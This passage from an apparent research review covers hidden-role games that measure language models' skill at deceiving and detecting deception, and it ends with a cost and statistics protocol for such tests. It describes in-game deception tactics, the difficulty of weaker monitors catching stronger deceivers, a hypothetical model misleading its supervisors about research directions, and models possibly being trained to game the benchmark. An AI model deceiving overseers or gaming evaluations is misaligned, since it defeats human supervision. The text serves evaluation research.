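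But the software may have hidden differences in deceptive skill. After each kill, it gave the impostor an alibi and three possible lies to choose from, and it rejected messages in which the impostor incriminated itself. This helps weak deceivers most, which narrows the gap between them and strong ones. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's impostors had to invent their own lies, which might be why stronger models had a larger advantage in that study.

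The detection scores are also close to what a crewmate could get by ignoring all the evidence. Giving every player the same, correct average probability of being an impostor would score about 0.82 in a five-player game with one impostor and 0.77 in a six-player game with two. The models averaged 0.87 and 0.75, so they did slightly worse than this baseline when there were two impostors. They may still have suspected the right players, since this measure heavily penalises confident mistakes.

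### Two skills that may grow together

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) found that models that were better at deceiving also tended to be better at detecting deception. In its card game, five players secretly choose before each mission whether to cooperate or defect. The game shuffles the cards they play before revealing them, so sabotage can look like bad luck. After a discussion, the cooperators vote on whom to accuse. Among 12 models, those that made better accusations as cooperators also tended to sabotage more successfully as defectors.

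Olson and colleagues conclude that skill at deceiving and skill at detecting deception develop together, but they report no correlation coefficient. Because the models chose their own roles, some scores rest on few missions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best saboteur but defected in only about 5% of missions, and about 90% of those defections occurred in two of the game's ten settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best accuser but cooperated only 20% of the time.

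The relationship between skill at deceiving and skill at detecting deception may differ from model to model. He and colleagues rated ten models at Resistance, a game in which hidden saboteurs try to join the teams sent on missions. GPT-5 mini had the highest rating at keeping saboteurs out (1,296) but a middling rating as a saboteur (1,076). Qwen2.5 3B was also middling as a saboteur (1,050) but had the lowest rating at keeping saboteurs out (603).

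In games that score only results, a low deception score can also reflect reluctance to deceive rather than a lack of skill. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game in which one player knows which room is deadly, GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run.

### Sonnet 4.5 as the Parsnip

Bicuspid Valve's last experiments matched a stronger deceiver against weaker detectors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the Parsnip against Grok 4.1 Fast under the original rules and then against three models under the revised rules, which make the game a draw if nobody is eliminated.

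| Carrots | If nobody is eliminated | Sonnet won | Sonnet was caught | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | the Parsnip wins | 10 of 10 | 0 | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | draw | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | draw | 9 of 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | draw | 5 of 9 | 3 | 1 |

Grok had caught the Parsnip in 78% of its tournament games, so Sonnet was clearly much harder to catch than the tournament's Parsnips. With no catches, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate extends up to 31% for ten games and up to 17% for all 20.

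Under the revised rules, Sonnet could win only if the group eliminated a Carrot, and Grok's group did so in all ten games. Bicuspid Valve believes Sonnet actively turned the Groks against each other. That may be right, but a group that eliminated players at random would also eliminate a Carrot in all ten games about 11% of the time.

The games between copies of Sonnet are even less conclusive. Bicuspid Valve ran out of money before the tenth game. Sonnet caught the deceiver in three of the nine games played, or 33%, with a confidence interval from 7% to 70%. Random elimination would do at least as well about a quarter of the time, so these games alone don't show that Sonnet can detect its own deception. They do suggest that it was better at this than the weaker models, which never caught Sonnet in 20 games under the same rules (p ≈ 0.02).

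Bicuspid Valve concludes that to catch a deceiver, a model must be at least close to it in intelligence. That is plausible, but Sonnet's Carrots may have done better because they were familiar with Sonnet's tactics, not because they were stronger. Testing Sonnet's Parsnip against a different strong model would help separate the two explanations.

### Do stronger models detect more?

Stronger models usually seem to be better at games with hidden roles. Across the ten models He and colleagues tested, ratings in these games correlated at 0.81 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.90 with scores on ToMBench, a test of reasoning about what other people know and believe. In most of the games, the smallest models were not reliably better than chance at voting for hidden opponents.

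But there are large exceptions. In Mini-Mafia, the small Grok 3 Mini was a better villager than Claude Opus 4.1, while Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than chance. A single habit, such as distrusting a detective who speaks up early, might outweigh a strong model's advantage in general ability.

Most of these findings concern models that are now old. The models in Carrot-Parsnip, Mini-Mafia, Among Us and LieCraft date from 2025 or earlier. Mirakhor's study includes somewhat newer ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these also trail the leading models of late 2026. We can't tell from these studies whether the gap between models' ability to deceive and their ability to detect deception has since grown or closed.

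One test from November 2026 did use newer models, which played Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf with many special roles. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Patel (2026) ran 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, was rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which corresponds to winning 92% of games between the two. This is a large improvement in seven months, but the rating covers the whole game, including long-term planning and coordination, so it doesn't show how much better Astra is at detecting deception.

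One of Patel's games shows how a deceiver can exploit a detector's sensible reasoning. Astra played the evil team, and its leader, the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. One of the Demon's teammates suggested that the Demon accuse him, and the Demon did. The good team, played by Claude Opus 5.5, executed the teammate, and a good player who could learn the executed player's role truthfully confirmed that he had been evil. This confirmation made the Demon the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

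### Detectors weaker than the deceiver

The contest between Grok and Sonnet resembles a common problem in supervising AI. A developer that doesn't fully trust its strongest model has no stronger model to check it, and a copy of the same model may be no more trustworthy, so the monitor may have to be an older or smaller model. If a detector has to be about as capable as the deceiver, such a monitor will miss the most skilful deception.

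Weaker models can detect deception well when there are facts to check. In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI took part in a lie-detection competition in which a judge with 9 billion parameters assessed suspect models with 27 to 120 billion. EleutherAI's method first had the judge answer the question itself, without seeing the suspect's reply. The judge then broke the reply into separate claims and assessed whether it was deceptive. In the competition's validation data, this method gave a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for the organisers' simpler judge.

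Another of EleutherAI's experiments suggests why this works. The team collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," which was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Judges from three model families still ranked a lie above an honest reply 66–76% of the time. Checking whether the 9-billion-parameter judge could answer the question itself did better, at 82%. The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew.

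Fact-checking fails when the suspect knows things that the judge doesn't. EleutherAI expects it to become less effective as models grow more capable, because those models may lie about how they weighed evidence or made a judgement call. EleutherAI sees no clear way for a judge less capable than the suspect to be useful against such lies. For example, a strong model could mislead its supervisors about which of two research directions is more promising without making any false statement that a weaker model could look up.

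Carrot-Parsnip is an extreme case of the same difficulty. The only fact the Parsnip can misstate is its own role, so Grok had almost nothing to check and had to judge Sonnet by how it talked. Grok's failure therefore suggests that weak monitors may struggle when they have only conversation to go on, but it is much weaker evidence about monitors that can also inspect files, test results or records of what a model did.

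## How can such a test be made cheap and repeatable?

Bicuspid Valve ran only nine games between copies of Sonnet because the money ran out. Most of the questions these tests leave open need hundreds of games, so which ones can be answered depends largely on the price of a game.

### What a game costs

| Game | Players run on | Cost of one game | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot-Parsnip | GPT-4o mini | $0.02–0.03 | 2 minutes |
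| Carrot-Parsnip, tournament | five cheap models | about $0.024 ($6 for 250 games) | not reported |
| Carrot-Parsnip | one Sonnet 4.5, four cheap players | about $0.10 | not reported |
| Apple-Banana | mostly GPT-4o mini | 3 to 5 times Carrot-Parsnip | not reported |
| WOLF | the researchers' own GPU | 12–13 minutes of computing | 12–13 minutes |
| Secret Hitler | Sonnet 4.5 | $14 | about an hour |

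The single game of Secret Hitler cost as much as 560 games of Carrot-Parsnip with GPT-4o mini, partly because it used a more expensive model. If four cheap players account for about 2 cents of the 10-cent game, the one Sonnet player cost about 8 cents, and five Sonnet players would cost about 40 cents. On that rough estimate, switching to Sonnet multiplies the price by 16, and switching to Secret Hitler multiplies it by another 35.

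Long games are expensive mainly because a language model keeps no memory between calls. Whenever a player speaks or votes, the program has to send the rules and the whole conversation again. Suppose the rules take r tokens (the word fragments in which companies bill) and each message takes m. With P players and n messages, the models read a total of

(n + P) × r + [n(n − 1)/2 + Pn] × m

tokens. Each message and each vote requires one reading of the rules. The first speaker reads no messages, the second reads one, and so on, which adds up to n(n − 1)/2, and then every voter reads all n. For Carrot-Parsnip, with 15 messages and five players, the total is 20r + 180m. Doubling the discussion to six rounds gives 35r + 585m, so the conversation part more than triples. Doubling the players instead gives 40r + 735m.

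Reasoning tokens, which a model writes for itself before it answers, can cost more than an entire game with GPT-4o mini. xAI charges $2.50 per million output tokens for Grok 4.3. If each of the 20 calls in a game used 1,000 reasoning tokens, they would add 5 cents, twice the price of the GPT-4o mini game.

Extra measurements also require more model calls. In WOLF, Agarwal and colleagues had the speaker label each statement and about five listeners judge it. When fixed rules replaced the language model's analysis, a game took less than 30 seconds.

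Costa and Vicente saved money by putting the rules first in every prompt and adding new messages at the end, because many companies charge less for the start of a prompt if they have just processed it. They also saved by cutting messages off at 200 characters, but a limit like this can damage the evidence. In the games behind *Tells of a Lying Machine*, 22% of messages came within five characters of the 240-character limit, so many of them probably lost their endings. The prompt should state the limit, and the report should include the number of messages that reached it.

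### How many games are enough

Suppose a group really eliminates the Parsnip in 25% of games, and a researcher wants to show that this beats the 20% expected from eliminating a random player. Two choices fix the number of games. One is the risk of a false positive, here 5% in a one-sided test. The other is the power, the chance of detecting an edge that exists, here 80%. With p₀ for the chance rate and p₁ for the true rate, the usual approximation is

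n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. For 25% against 20%,

n = [0.658 + 0.364]² / 0.0025 ≈ 420

| True rate of catching the Parsnip | Games needed | Cost at 2.5 cents a game | Time, one game after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2,530 | $63 | 84 hours |
| 25% | 420 | $10 | 14 hours |
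| 30% | 110 | $3 | under 4 hours |
| 40% | 30 | under $1 | 1 hour |

Running 20 games at once would cut the 14 hours to about 42 minutes. Bicuspid Valve's first run of 250 games found a five-point edge, though it had only a 56% chance of detecting one that size.

Comparing two models takes far more games, because both rates are uncertain. A two-sided test needs about 1,090 games per model to distinguish 25% from 20%. Comparing many models also produces false differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports a simulation of four equally good models in which six pairwise tests at the 5% level found at least one difference 19% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can correct for this with Holm's method. The method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05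 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. A tournament of five models has ten pairs, so the clearest difference needs p < 0.005.

The number of games matters more than the number of votes. In 420 games the Carrots cast 1,680 votes, but Carrots who have heard the same conversation tend to agree. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

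1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of votes per game and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, and the 1,680 votes carry as much information as 672 independent ones. The same applies when a model judges one transcript many times. With ρ = 0.8, judging each of 50 transcripts 20 times gives as much information as about 62 independent judgements, so a researcher with money left should spend it on new transcripts rather than repeated judgements.

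Resampling whole games is a simple way to account for the dependence between messages from the same game. *Tells of a Lying Machine* reports margins of error from 5,000 resamplings, each drawing games at random and keeping all the messages from a drawn game together. The method needs enough games. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for related methods, and states that with 11 to 20 groups a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8–12% of the time.

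### Why the same settings give different answers

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely next token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. With hosted models, the answers often vary anyway. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature 0, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%.

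Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes variation in a model's output to changes in batch size. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because it rounds at every step, a different order gives slightly different probabilities. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks first. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation and found that it hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

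A seed fixes the random draws that a model makes at higher temperatures, but it can't prevent differences caused by rounding or by a company changing its servers. OpenAI offers only "(mostly) consistent output" with a seed, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025). Some models no longer accept these settings. Since October 2026, the newest version of Anthropic's interface has returned an error if a program sets the temperature.

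Small differences grow in live play because if one word changes, everyone reads and responds to the new wording. Even if each of the 20 calls in a game repeated exactly 95% of the time, only 36% of games would be identical (0.95²⁰).

Researchers should therefore expect a repeated test to produce a similar rate, though the individual games may differ. Two runs of 420 games with a true rate of 25% will usually differ by less than six percentage points, and a bigger gap suggests that something has changed. Researchers also have little reason to insist on temperature 0. Costa and Vicente used 0.7 for every model that allowed it, and found no significant change in win rates in pilot runs at 0.5 and 0.9.

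A researcher can at least keep a full record of how the test was run. For example, *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) lists, for each model, the name requested, the name the company's server returned, and any settings sent. It also reports that all the calls ran between 09:05 and 09:08 UTC on 1 September 2026, and marks the companies' undisclosed default settings as unknown. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) adds the precaution of running any two conditions being compared on the same day, so that an unannounced update can't affect only one of them.

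### When the tested model disappears

Nobody can now rerun the Carrot-Parsnip tournament in its original form through the companies' own services, because Anthropic has retired two of the models and requests to them fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 20 April 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Haiku 3, two months after Bicuspid Valve's post appeared. Sonnet 4.5 followed on 30 November. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027.

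Grok 4.1 Fast, the tournament's best detector, is the riskiest model to retest. According to xAI's *Migration Guides*, requests for it have gone to Grok 4.3 since 15 May 2026. The old code still runs, so a careless rerun would report Grok 4.3's score under Grok 4.1 Fast's name and be billed at a different price. The returned model name might reveal the switch, but only if the program saves it.

The model names in the original post are also too vague to identify exactly which models played. xAI sold Grok 4.1 Fast in reasoning and non-reasoning versions, and the post doesn't specify which was used. "Ministral 8b" could mean the original model or its successor, Ministral 3 (8B), which Mistral's *Ministral 8B* recommends as a replacement. The public code may show which versions were used. Costa and Vicente list exact identifiers, but "deepseek-chat" contains no version number, unlike "claude-sonnet-4-20250514".

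Companies can also change a model without changing its name. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* allows silent updates to experimental and preview models but not to those in general release, so a test should avoid previews.

Open-weight models solve most of these problems because anyone can keep a copy of the file. Two of the tournament's five models, Llama 4 Maverick and Ministral 8B, are open-weight. Costa and Vicente ran three small models on their own computers and specified the exact files, including the compression. Such models may be too weak to play well, but one can serve as a fixed reference. If its score changes between two runs, the prompts or the program must have changed.

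Researchers should store prompts and results in their own files, because OpenAI has set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both its hosted evaluation tools and its prompt storage service.

### Unusable answers

Models sometimes reply in a form that the program can't read, and how the researcher handles these replies can change the result. In one run in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, the model Kimi gave only 317 usable verdicts on 480 messages. Counting the unusable answers as errors puts its accuracy at 43.8%, which looks worse than guessing. Excluding them raises it to about 66%, which looks like modest skill.

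Costa and Vicente's program casts a random vote when it can't parse a player's answer. This keeps the game going but moves the score towards chance. If 10% of a villager's votes were unreadable, a true accuracy of 86% would appear as 82%. In Carrot-Parsnip, a missing vote would make it harder to reach the three votes needed for an elimination. No rule for handling these failures is right for every game, so the report should give the number of failures for each model and role, and the main result both with and without them. Such a count might have explained the two games missing from Bicuspid Valve's all-Carrot experiment.

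### Live play or fixed transcripts

In live play, no model can have memorised the conversation, and the games get harder as the players improve. *ZEROSUMEVAL* (Alyahya, Khan and colleagues, 2025) is a testing framework built on this kind of competition, with games ranging from chess to computer-security contests.

The protection is incomplete because a model can learn about a game without having seen the particular conversation. Bicuspid Valve's observation that Parsnips accuse people too early is on the public internet, and future models may be trained on it. They could then wait before accusing anyone when playing as Parsnips, and quickly accuse the first accuser when playing as Carrots. The game would then partly measure whether a model had been trained on the post.

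The bigger weakness of live play is that the score depends on the opponent, and companies retire old models.

Fixed transcripts keep the opponent constant even after that model is retired, so Haiku's messages as the Parsnip can still be used to test detectors released years from now. Comparing two models also takes fewer cases when both judge the same ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* repeats a calculation in which 969 shared questions are enough to detect a gap of three percentage points, assuming a particular level of disagreement between the models. Distinguishing 25% from 22% in separate live games would take about 3,100 games per model.

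A judge reads the rules and the 15 messages once, which takes r + 15m tokens, compared with 20r + 180m for playing the game. Judging a transcript should therefore cost between a twentieth and a twelfth as much as playing the game, or at most about a fifth of a cent with GPT-4o mini.

Published transcripts can end up in training data along with their answers. They also test only part of the skill, because a judge can't ask Ben a question and see how he reacts. A set of transcripts becomes outdated as models improve. If all the Parsnips in it were played by weak models, a high score is little evidence that a judge can catch strong ones.

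Live games supply new conversations with known roles, and the saved transcripts then give every later model the same task.

### A complete protocol

This plan uses Carrot-Parsnip, and its costs assume a model priced like GPT-4o mini.

1. Write down the plan and post it publicly with a date before the first real game. The main score is how often the group eliminates the Parsnip, tested against 20% in 425 games. State how to treat failures, and don't stop early because the result looks good. *Tells of a Lying Machine* openly says that its authors chose their analyses after seeing earlier results, which makes a surprising finding harder to trust.

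2. Choose a model in general release with a dated identifier, and one open-weight model as the fixed reference. Save the open-weight file. Record the requested and returned names, the settings and the time of every call.

3. Write the prompts with a stated message limit. Ask for each vote in a fixed format, together with the probability that each of the other players is the Parsnip. Getting both in one answer avoids paying for another reading of the conversation.

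4. Play ten practice games to check the cost, the rules and the answer format. Fix what is broken, freeze the prompts, and throw these games away.

5. Balance names and speaking order. Five names and five positions in the first round make 25 combinations, so 425 games can give the Parsnip each combination exactly 17 times. Shuffle everything else, and save the random seed that the game program used. Unlike a model's seed, this one really does reproduce the same draws.

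6. Play the 425 games, with the same model in every seat. A second model can take the Parsnip's seat in a separate run.

7. On the same days, play 200 control games, of which half have no Parsnip. Tell the players the odds and let them vote for nobody. In each all-honest game, the program secretly marks one Carrot, who gets the same instructions as the others. The hit rate is how often the group eliminates a real Parsnip, and the false-alarm rate is how often it eliminates a marked Carrot. If a different model plays the Parsnip, it must also play the marked Carrot. With 100 games of each kind, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 23%.

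8. When an answer is unreadable, ask once more with the same prompt. If that fails too, record a missing vote, and never invent one.

9. Remove the votes and private reasoning from the 200 control games, replace the players' names, and give each transcript to each judge in a new conversation. *AMEL* (2026) found that earlier messages in a conversation slightly bias a model's later judgements (d = 0.17). Ask how likely each player is to be the Parsnip, and how likely it is that there is none. A judge with no skill would give a real Parsnip a higher probability than a marked Carrot only half the time.

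10. Calculate margins of error by resampling whole games, and correct for the number of models compared. With enough judges, a statistical model of the kind that Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend can also estimate how hard each transcript is. Publish the prompts, code, logs and failure counts, but hold back 50 transcripts chosen at random. If a later model does much better on the published transcripts than on those 50, it has probably seen the answers.

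The whole plan, including two judges, costs about $17. A version with 110 main games and 100 control games costs about $6, but it can reliably detect a group only if that group catches the Parsnip at least 30% of the time.
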